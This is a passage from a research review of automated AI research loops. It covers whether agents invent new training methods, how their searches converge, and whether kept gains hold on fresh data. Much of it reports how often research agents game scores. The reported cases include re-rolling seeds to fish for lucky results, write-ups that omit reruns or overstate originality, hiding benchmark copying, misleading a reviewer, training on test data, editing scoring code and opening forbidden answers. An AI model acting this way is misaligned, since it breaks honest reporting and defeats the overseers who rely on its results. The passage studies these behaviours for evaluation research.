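An agent may be able to tune an existing script without switching to a different approach. Epoch AI built a harder test, InnovationEval, in which an agent must discover a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The test compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong baseline to improve on, but no internet access.

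On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. Its method also slowed training, and after adjusting for that, Owen and Bye credit it with 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable's method brought no improvement.

An agent that runs out of ideas can start relying on luck. When Fable and Sol stopped making progress, neither found a better direction. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, a practice known as re-rolling. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

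The 15 percent reflects more than getting stuck, because newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reimplementing SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It abandoned a method known to work, as the two-change example would lead us to expect when an idea helps only once all its parts are in place. It may also have made mistakes in the code. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

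Epoch saw similar habits when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent of the marks in October 2026. By November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent, but none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They had no incumbent to protect, so a keep-or-revert rule cannot be the only source of such habits.

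### History or prior belief?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an extreme case of agents settling on one approach. Teams of five Claude agents, sharing a leaderboard, looked for ways to train faults out of small language models. Of the methods they proposed to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

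The agents nevertheless kept improving their scores, and Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth of ideas does not correlate with performance. Their main comparison found that within each run, diversity stayed flat or fell slightly while the best score so far rose. This is not a strong test, because the best score so far can never fall.

They also note that runs reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter, and call this exploratory phase the productive part. But luck alone would produce a similar curve, as it does with reruns of unchanged code. If the roughly 150 scores in a run were random, the best score so far would also get, on average, 80 percent of the way to its final value in the first quarter. Diversity was also only slightly higher early in the runs than later.

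In a better test, on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), Chen and colleagues compared three groups of seven teams, with five agents per team. The first group received no human ideas, the second received one idea per team, shared by all five agents, and the third received a different idea for each agent. Teams with five ideas began with more variety than teams with one (1.9 bits against 1.5), but lost that advantage within about 20 methods. Variety was later only about 0.4 bits in all three groups. The groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable, with the teams without human ideas finishing slightly ahead.

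Some teams also changed course, which a search locked into one method would not have done. On jailbreaks and on a fault called concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from training on good answers to training on preferences around the middle of the run, once that scored better.

Convergence counts as path dependence only if the run's own history caused it. The agents might instead share a belief, learned in training or from the literature, about what works, or the popular method might be the best one. Repeated runs from scratch should settle on different methods if history is the cause, but on the same method if the cause is a shared belief or the method's merit.

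Most of the evidence favours belief or merit as the explanation for the convergence. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the dominant literature on each fault, and the favourite method differs from fault to fault. The five human ideas gave the agents a different history, but their effect on variety soon disappeared. However, a team can also lose variety by settling on whichever of its ideas scored well first. In Prime Intellect's speed contest, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas. In the runs that Audran-Reiss and colleagues analyzed, AIDE chose one of two model types in 70 percent of its first drafts, before it had any incumbent to build on. Another program using the same language model spread its drafts more widely, so the prompt and search design also matter. The main evidence on the other side comes from Saponati's broken scorer, because those agents changed their habits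 when the feedback changed.

The right remedy depends on why the loop is stuck. Restarts and archives help when the cause is the loop's history, but an agent that favours one method will return to it after every restart. Widening that agent's search requires changing the model, the prompt or the rules for proposals. Chen and colleagues changed the rules for proposals in searches on two faults, sycophancy and power seeking, by rejecting any idea that a second model did not rate as surprising enough. The filtered search beat the ordinary one on the sycophancy score and matched it on power seeking. In separate behavioural tests, its method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but its method for sycophancy was worse.

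## Do kept gains hold on data the loop never scored?

The surprise filter's method for sycophancy won on the score but lost in a separate test of behaviour. If that happens often, a loop's log is a poor guide to what the loop achieved. The four views imply different outcomes. If kept changes are mostly real progress, most of the gain should survive on fresh data. If they are mostly luck, the gain should shrink a lot. If the gain came from a gaming edit, it should vanish once someone closes the loophole. If the loop's only fault is getting stuck, the gain should hold but be smaller than it could have been.

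New data can be more questions from the same benchmark, measurements of the same quantity from later years, a different benchmark for the same fault, or data from actual use. The bounds of Bertran, Roth and Wu cover only new data from the same source. Several loops have been tested on harder kinds of new data, with mixed results.

### Ten faults and a combined score

Chen and colleagues, whose agents quickly settled on one family of methods, ran the most thorough test. Each team worked on one fault in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

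Each team had five agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the shared leaderboard and a literature survey, then wrote a program that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result. Agents did not have to build on the top entry, so this is a looser ratchet than autoresearch.

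For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

```
closed = (score - baseline) / (1 - baseline)

baseline = the untrained model's score; a perfect score is 1
```

The agents optimized the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 40 percent of the distance on each of three benchmarks scores 0.40. One that closes 90, 30 and 0 percent has the same ordinary average but scores zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions. So an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by excelling on another.

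The benchmarks for a given fault also test for it in different ways. Those for jailbreaks disguise harmful requests with an added string of text, a role-play persona or a change of wording. The benchmarks averaged about 200 items each, so a typical selection set had 600 to 1,000 items. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test items.

Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per fault from the agents by storing it under a user account that only the evaluator could read. Some of these held-out benchmarks differed greatly from the scored ones. The one for prompt injection tests a model that uses tools, which the scored benchmarks do not. The one for power seeking was only a different set of text-adventure games from a benchmark the agents were already trying to improve their scores on.

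### What carried over

The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. If each result were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a thousand times. This is strong evidence that the training had a real effect, but beating the untrained model is a weak test, since a method that kept only a tenth of its gain would also pass.

The gains also appeared when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The result on these larger models is slightly too favourable, because for this test they chose the leading method with the best held-out score.

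Petri is an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the target, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. It gives a cleaner check because nobody used it to select anything in these runs. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. The table gives Petri scores, where lower is safer.

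| Position among valid methods | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had nearly all the improvement that the audit could detect. On prompt injection, the middle method accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points gained, and on deception the top method was no safer than the middle one. The run made real progress, but much of the climb from the middle to the top may have been luck or tuning to the particular benchmarks. The audit might also be too coarse to detect later gains, since the deception scores have margins of about ±0.6. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per fault and leave the question open.

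The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on, but this comparison used the benchmarks the loop scored. The agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

### One benchmark at a time

To find out whether the combined score mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team optimize its score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. They then retrained the team's winning method and tested it on the other benchmarks. The method closed 70.9 percent of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmark the team had used. Of two others, it closed 2.0 percent of the distance on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other.

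A repeat of the experiment, this time on jailbreaks, used three teams of eight agents, each optimizing for a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them.

| Benchmark climbed | Distance closed there by the median agent's best method | Average change on three unseen refusal benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 0.03 of zero |
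| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 0.03 of zero |

These gains are too large to be luck. Accuracy measured on 200 items has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, and the prompt-injection method kept its gain after retraining. The method would probably also do well on new items from the same benchmark, and a bound like Bertran, Roth and Wu's could correctly certify that. But the method was meant to make the model resist prompt injection in general, and the training didn't do that.

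A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the target refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1 percent of the distance on HarmBench and 95.2 percent on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6 and 43.1 percent for the accepted ones. In the most extreme case, a trained model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests, below the required 58 percent. Even with this check, the best accepted methods failed to carry over to data the loop had not scored, so blocking one shortcut did not make a single benchmark a good guide.

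### The cost in instruction-following

The same study shows how a loop can lose something its score doesn't measure. Every trained model was run on three capability tests: 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format. The evaluator disqualified a method only if the method's 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

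For the ten methods that Chen and colleagues report, MMLU scores held steady or improved on eight faults and GSM8K scores on seven, but IFEval scores fell on all ten. The IFEval drops were 9.5 to 12.0 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. All the methods still passed the check, because it uses so few prompts that it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

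None of these drops was large enough on its own to fail the check. But all ten scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the fact that all the tests used the same prompts and some faults shared a target model. The rule is also more lenient than an ordinary significance test, which would detect a difference of about 9 or 10 points between two scores on 200 prompts each and might have caught some of these losses.

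An agent that only has to avoid disqualification can use up the whole allowance for lost capability if that helps its score, which it may well have done here. One agent warned in the write-up of its deception method that a model trained to ignore pressure added to a question might also ignore a harmless formatting request. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. The check does always compare against the untrained model, so small losses can't keep adding up across kept versions without a version eventually failing the check.

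### A leak and a lucky snapshot

Agents can also mistake a leak for progress without trying to cheat. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a system whose agents wrote a simulator for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game, and trained a neural network to play it. Over 20 days, the agents ran about 10,000 experiments and delivered 23 versions of the player. They measured progress mainly by how often the player finished first in simulated games.

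One change let the player try moves in copies of the current game before choosing. It seemed to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 percentage points. But the copies included the random number generator's state, so the player saw the actual upcoming cards and combat results. Once the agents gave each copy new random numbers, the measured change was -0.65 points, with a margin of 1.14.

Another false gain came from selection alone. The agents saved many snapshots of the network during training and picked the one that did best on a set of random seeds, which determine the cards and combats in the test games. That snapshot was 1.2 to 2.1 points better on those seeds but 0.7 points worse on unseen ones. After that, the agents delivered a version only if it was still better on seeds that hadn't been used to choose it.

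The overall gain held on three unseen seeds, where the first-place rate rose from 1.9 percent for the first version to 41.5 percent for the last. Each figure comes from 24,576 games, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. On the game's public ladder, where the player played against people, its rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000, which placed it in the server's top 100.

Testing on unseen seeds can't reveal an error in the simulator, because every seed runs through the same code. The tenth version nearly doubled its predecessor's first-place rate in simulation, from 12.8 to 24.2 percent, but on the ladder its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Technical failures affected 18 of those games. Ma and Wang also traced the fall to weak play in the early and middle game, which had not shown up in the simulated test. Over the whole project, live games led the agents to make 184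 corrections, including fixes to the rules, the inputs and the simulated opponents.

### A loop with 65 data points

A much smaller selection set lets us follow what individual kept changes did. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) adapted autoresearch to a standard problem at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia: how to combine 23 experts' forecasts of euro area growth into one. The simple average is known to be hard to beat. The score was the combined forecast's error over 65 past quarters.

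Shin ran the loop three times, for 201 to 232 experiments each, and the agents kept between 42 and 61 edits. Shin assembled the holdout data, 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the runs, so the agents had no holdout file to read. The table shows the reduction in error compared with the simple average, and a negative number means a larger error.

| Version | 65 quarters the loop scored | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
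|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, final | 14.2% | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| Run 2, final | 49.0% | 18.9% | 26.1% |
| Run 2 without its bias correction | 13.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Run 3, earlier version | 13.1% | -2.0% | -14.0% |
| Run 3, final | 19.2% | -8.9% | -16.5% |

Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39 percent of their gain on the holdout, and more if the pandemic year is left out. Most of Run 2's gain depended on one idea, which shifts each forecast to offset 80 percent of the latest error. Removing this shift reduced a gain of 13.1 percent on the scored quarters to 1.0 percent. The shift should work on new data if forecasters who were too low last quarter tend to be too low again.

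In run 3, the ratchet kept changes that probably did harm. Between the earlier and the final version, the agent blended in a second method and adjusted some settings. The error fell on the scored quarters but rose on the holdout.

These results are suggestive at best. A one-sided test of whether the method beats the simple average gives p-values of 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2. When Shin rebuilt the data from newer sources, Run 3 was 3.8 percent better than the simple average over the full holdout, but still about 20 percent worse when 2020 was excluded. Shin also notes that the language model may have learned about the holdout years in training.

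The agents' instructions were to tune one method without combining it with others. Run 2 moved far from that method and did best on the holdout, while Run 3 stayed closest to it and did worst. So an agent's departure from the instructions isn't a reliable sign that its gain is false.

### Competitions, bookshops and speed records

Organisers of machine learning competitions withhold a test set, which serves as a natural holdout. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's medal rate on an easier subset of MLE-bench from 39.6 to 47.7 percent by improving how it searched and edited code. They also found that the agents often chose the wrong program to submit. Choosing by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This range is an upper bound, because choosing by test score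 also favours programs that scored well by luck.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, looked for the cause. In earlier systems, agents reported their own validation scores and each program split the data itself, so a bug or a lucky split could inflate a score. The new system splits the labelled data once for all programs: 80 percent for training, 10 percent for guiding the search and 10 percent for choosing the final program. The agents see scores on the second part but not its labels, and see nothing of the third.

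With this arrangement, the average position on the competitions' test sets rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours of searching to the 83.1st after 72, whereas earlier agents had tended to get worse when they searched for longer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their ablations that the apparent overfitting came from noisy evaluation, not from programs memorizing the validation data. This supports luck over gaming as the explanation for this gap.

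*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments in which Amazon tested the loop over twelve weeks on two parts of a commercial book recommendation system. In one part, the agent rewrote the code that trains embeddings, lists of numbers that place related books near one another. The score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books nearest to one they had already bought. Engineers had reached 3.79 percent after four weeks by hand, and the loop reached 6.90 percent, or 1.82 times as much.

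The 6.90 percent comes from the best of 11 dates. Over all 11, the same model averaged 6.18 percent, 1.63 times the engineers' figure, so about three quarters of the gain remained. The comparison is imperfect because it sets an average over 11 dates against a single number for the baseline. But the agent had far fewer chances to get lucky than in an overnight run of autoresearch, because each iteration took 9 to 19 hours and 18 percent of them failed for technical reasons.

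In the other part, the agent grouped books into a hierarchy and was scored on how similar the books in each group were. It raised this score by making the groups smaller, until many of the deepest ones contained a single book. Chandran and colleagues then limited the number of levels and tracked two more measures, genre purity and typical group size. In 15 runs, no version met the targets for all three measures, although the similarity score more than doubled over the campaign. Results with real customers were still pending for both systems.

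People have run a similar ratchet for longer in the NanoGPT speedrun, where they compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on the same validation text as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. One early human record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so an idea found by optimizing for one small benchmark can also work on far larger models.

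AI agents share the credit with people for four of the 77 records. Their changes included faster memory access, a combined loss calculation and a higher minimum for the learning rate. One agent also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. These are useful improvements, but none has carried over as widely as Muon, and the same is true of most recent human records. Four records are too few to tell whether agents' ideas carry over less often than people's. The list of records also excludes every failed attempt, by people or agents.

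### Which gains held?

The clearest difference between the gains that held and those that didn't was the variety of the data the loop scored, at least when the fresh data came from a different source.

| Loop | What it scored | Protection | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, combined score | 3 to 5 benchmarks, about 200 items each | test items hidden | better than the untrained model for 10 of 10 faults |
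| Chen and colleagues, single benchmark | 1 benchmark | test items hidden | no real average gain for any of 4 teams |
| Ma and Wang, copied games | simulated games | future random numbers leaked | gain vanished |
| Ma and Wang, best snapshot | simulated games | no leak reported | gain turned slightly negative |
| Ma and Wang, delivered versions | simulated games, with a second check | unseen seeds for the second check | gain held, also against people |
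| Shin | 65 quarters of one series | holdout assembled later | 2 of 3 runs held, with smaller gains |
| Chandran and colleagues, embeddings | one measure of purchases | scorer locked | about three quarters of the gain held |

Protecting the test data is necessary, since a leak produced the largest false gain in first-place rate in the Hearthstone project. But the single-benchmark teams never saw a test item, and their gains still didn't carry over.

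The size of the selection set matters most when the gains are small. It explains the snapshot result and fits Hu and Tang's finding that inflation shrinks as the selection set grows. It doesn't explain the other cases well. Shin's loop had the fewest data points, yet the gains held in two of its three runs, and the single-benchmark teams' gains were far too large to be noise.

Loops with a single measure succeeded when the fresh data resembled the data they had scored, such as later quarters of the same series or other days in the same shop. Ma and Wang's system also got variety from outside its score, because games against people kept correcting the simulator.

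Autoresearch has a very large selection set but little variety, so the main risk on fresh data is that a kept edit helps only with the one text file, processor and five-minute limit used in the search. Karpathy's 24-layer test added some variety after the search ended.

The case for variety still rests mainly on one study. Its single-benchmark teams also had fewer items to climb than the teams with a combined score, so size and variety changed together. An experiment could separate them by giving teams of identical agents one of three selection sets:

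- 200 items from one benchmark
- 600 items from the same benchmark
- 200 items from each of three benchmarks on the same fault

In half the runs of each kind, the agents would be able to read the items and their answers, and in the other half they would see only scores. Eight runs for each of the six combinations would make 48 runs. Chen and colleagues report a cost of $4 an hour for each agent. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, and the whole experiment would cost about $46,000 plus processor time.

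The experimenters would retrain every version that set a new best score, using a new seed, and test it on unseen items from the benchmarks the teams had optimized for and on a benchmark that no team had optimized for. If luck is the main problem, gains measured on 200 items should shrink on unseen items from the same benchmark, and gains measured on 600 should shrink less. If loops mostly learn patterns specific to one benchmark, both single-benchmark groups should keep their gains on its unseen items but lose them on the other benchmark, where the three-benchmark group should keep more. If gaming is the main problem, the runs in which agents could read the test items should do worst on both tests, and the record of successive best versions would show whether the false part of the gain appeared in one step or grew over several.

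## How often do research agents game the score, and do they persist?

Published estimates of how often AI agents game a score range from 0.7 percent to 78 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up their tests and what they counted. Persistence also matters in a keep-or-revert loop, because an agent that keeps trying to game the score can use up the rest of the run, while a single attempt followed by a return to research does little harm. Researchers have measured the frequency of gaming much more carefully than its persistence.

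### Attempts in Anthropic's research runs

Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained faults out of small models, found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. A language model read the record of each method in chunks, including the agent's written reasoning, and rated each chunk from 1, for ordinary research, to 5, for a cheat the agent had carried out. A single chunk rated 4 or higher flagged the method, even if the attempt to cheat had failed, and a second model then reviewed the full record.

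| What the agent did | Methods |
|---|---|
| Re-ran the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Copied a benchmark's format in its training data and tried to hide this | 10 |
| Gave the reviewer a misleading account of a banned plan | 8 |

Some methods belong in more than one row. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. One agent that re-ran its model explained that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ranking methods by a noisy score does create an incentive to re-run them.

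Gaming looks rarer as a rate per method than it would to someone supervising a run. The study averaged about 160 methods per fault, so the 39 cases come to nearly four per fault. If the cases were spread evenly, a run of 150 methods would have a 98 percent chance of containing at least one. Most of the cases were re-rolls, though. Between 13 and 18 methods, or about 1 percent of all methods, involved one of the other two kinds of cheating.

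These agents also had few opportunities to game the score, because they never saw a test item and a monitor had to approve their code before they could train anything. The count includes only attempts that left a trace in the record, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The weak-to-strong researcher

An earlier Anthropic project gave its agents more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, many of which are wrong. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovered:

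```
recovered = (trained - weak) / (ceiling - weak)

weak    = the weak model's accuracy
trained = the strong model's accuracy after training with the agent's method
ceiling = the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels
```

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

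- **Patterns in the data.** The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the correct one. On a coding task, the agents grouped solutions by the language model that had written them, because some groups contained more correct solutions than others.
- **Lucky seeds.** In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, picked the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
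- **Hidden labels.** The agents worked out a few of the test labels by changing their answers and watching the score.
- **Running the solutions.** The agents wrote and ran tests to find out which programs were correct, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Running the solutions to label programs counts as gaming here because the project was meant to study what a strong model can learn from a weak one, though it would be sensible in ordinary work.

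Wen and colleagues say the gaming was worse because the agents could submit as often as they liked. But limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. This is not very surprising, because an agent can exploit a pattern in the data or run a program without submitting anything.

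Fresh test data did not reliably expose the tricks either, because the patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held in the harder test sets that Wen and colleagues had set aside. They therefore ran the main search on chat data, which was harder to game, and then tried two of the resulting methods on mathematics and code. The best method worked on both and the other only on mathematics, so the agents had made real progress as well. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the agents gamed the score.

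### Shortcuts planted in the data

How often agents game the score in an ordinary run depends on which opportunities happen to come up. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) instead builds an opportunity into every task, in the form of a shortcut that raises the score on public test data but fails on hidden data. It gave seven agents small prediction tasks of this kind, with keep-or-revert instructions adapted from Karpathy's.

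In one task, the rows of data come from different sources, such as users or devices:

```
target = part the features predict + fixed offset for the source + noise
```

The same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can estimate each source's offset and reuse it. The hidden data come from new sources, whose offsets the agent cannot know. In another task, rows of the public test data have near-copies in the training data. In the last, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50 percent.

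Two language models classed 57.1 percent of the final programs, on average, as gaming the score. The rate was 82.5 percent for the task with shared sources, 72.5 percent for near-copies and 16.3 percent for coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 76.1 percent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 percent, but more than half of its runs logged no experiments.

The 57.1 percent probably includes some honest work. Estimating an offset for each user is standard statistics if the same users will appear again, and the basic instructions didn't warn the agents that the hidden data would come from new users. The judges could class a program as gaming if it did much worse on hidden data, even if the agent reached it by ordinary optimization.

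The better evidence comes from the half of all runs in which Prasad and colleagues warned the agents against relying on leaks, duplicates or shared sources. The rate in those runs was still 54.0 percent. For six of the seven agents, in the large majority of cases that both judges flagged, the agent had recognized the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid before submitting it.

### Training a model with internet access

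*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to the work of an AI company. An agent had ten hours, one H100 processor and internet access to improve a small language model's score on one benchmark. It could not train on the benchmark's test data or submit a different model. A language model checked each run for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

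In one set of newly tested agents, the checker raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drew 12 of them in 84 runs. Eight of those 12 were on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where it had only 12 runs. If no run drew two flags, the checker flagged 14 percent of its runs overall, but two thirds of its HumanEval runs and only 4 of the other 72, so the average is a poor guide to the rate on any particular task.

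The violations ranged from blatant to subtle. Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it. Opus 4.6 studied which test items its model had failed and generated training examples to target them. In one case it also made superficial changes to copied problems, apparently to make them harder to recognize. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model from the internet and admitted this in a code comment.

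Ability alone doesn't explain which of the strongest agents cheat. Opus 4.6 had both the highest score (23.2 percent) and the most flags, so Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6 percent) and no flags.

### Editing the scorer and opening the answers

*RewardHackingAgents* lets experimenters lock the scorer and the test files separately. In its ordinary runs, agents told to improve a metric, with no mention of tampering, gamed the score by changing the scoring code in 50 percent of episodes. None read the test data during training. When the experimenters computed the score with an untouched copy of the code, none of the changes affected the result. This protection made the median run 25 to 31 percent longer.

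The 50 percent figure is weak evidence about current agents. It comes from two language models, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 2024 Qwen model with 7 billion. Any edit to the scoring file counted as an attempt to game the score, so a clumsy rewrite by a weak model could count. Each model also ran under two agent designs, and the reported rates combine them. The rate was exactly one half for both models, which could mean that one design always edited the scoring file and the other never did.

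*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents on ten kinds of task, few of them close to machine learning research. In a typical task, an agent must write a story for an interviewer assessing its ability, and a log in the workspace shows where to find another candidate's story. Noticing the log is allowed, but opening the story counts as cheating. Averaged over the ten categories, scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. When the task was to prove an open mathematical conjecture and the workspace pointed to a supposed proof, each of the nine agents cheated in at least half of its attempts.

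Agents cannot pass some of these tests honestly. In one, the agent must count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, but the checker accepts only a planted number unrelated to the picture. The rates therefore partly measure what agents do after repeated honest attempts have failed, a situation that also arises late in a research run.

The oldest figures come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, gamed the score in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the score in every run.

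### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counts as gaming | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | any exploit the evaluators found | run | 0.7% |
| METR, o3 on RE-Bench | any exploit the evaluators found | run | about 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | any clear attempt, including re-rolling | method | 2.4% |
| Rank and colleagues, Opus 4.6 | training on test data or using a banned model | ten-hour run | 14% |
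| *RewardHackingAgents* | any change to the scoring code | episode | 50% |
| Prasad and colleagues | a final program that relies on the planted shortcut | run | 57% |
| Phan and colleagues | mostly attempts to reach forbidden answers | average of ten categories | 11–78% |

Researchers disagree about what counts as gaming the score. Re-rolling makes up two thirds of the cases Chen and colleagues found, but when Karpathy's agent kept a new random seed, he merely called such findings fragile. Studies also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the public copy of one benchmark stores its evaluation data under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently mistaking it for training data.

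METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more than other tasks because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that option. But RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran in different software, so METR does not settle on a cause.

Agents that can game the score do not always do so, though. Before building their benchmark, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents in Karpathy's original autoresearch loop, where the agent can reach both the scoring code and the evaluation text. None clearly cheated, even when the researchers set impossible targets or told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. These trials are the most direct evidence about the loop, but they were small. Ten clean runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true cheating rate of 26 percent.

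Prasad and colleagues credit the clear instructions and the required use of git and a log. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents gamed most runs of their own benchmark, which uses nearly the same instructions. Their other suggestion seems more likely, that a training script offers an almost endless supply of small legitimate changes, so an agent always has another one to try.

The wording of the task can greatly affect how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues reran another group's chess test, in which an agent could secretly consult a chess engine. One sentence in the original prompt gave the aim as beating the best chess algorithms. When they changed that aim to measuring chess ability with other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to zero.

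An explicit warning had a large effect on some agents and almost none on others.

| Agent | Study | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Phan and colleagues | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Phan and colleagues | 46% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Phan and colleagues | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | Prasad and colleagues | 62% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prasad and colleagues | 79% | 73% |
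| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Prasad and colleagues | 51% | 59% |

Phan and colleagues' warning was just "Don't cheat!" It may have worked better because opening another candidate's file is obviously cheating, whereas looking up offsets resembles normal modelling. Their agents were also newer. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it, but the rate was 56 percent with or without that step.

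Telling an agent what the score is for may not stop it from re-rolling either. One developer asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws images as polygons, allowed it 20 submissions, and told it that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set. Its last 13 submissions used the same algorithm with different random seeds.

### Runs that turned into re-rolling

That run suggests an agent can get stuck gaming the score, but it involved only one agent and a small task. In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined larger runs. Each used four to six Claude agents, lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each containing a hypothesis and a result. The agents could read each other's work, and a leaderboard showed how each submission scored on data they couldn't see. Arcadia calls these data held-out, but they worked as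 a selection set.

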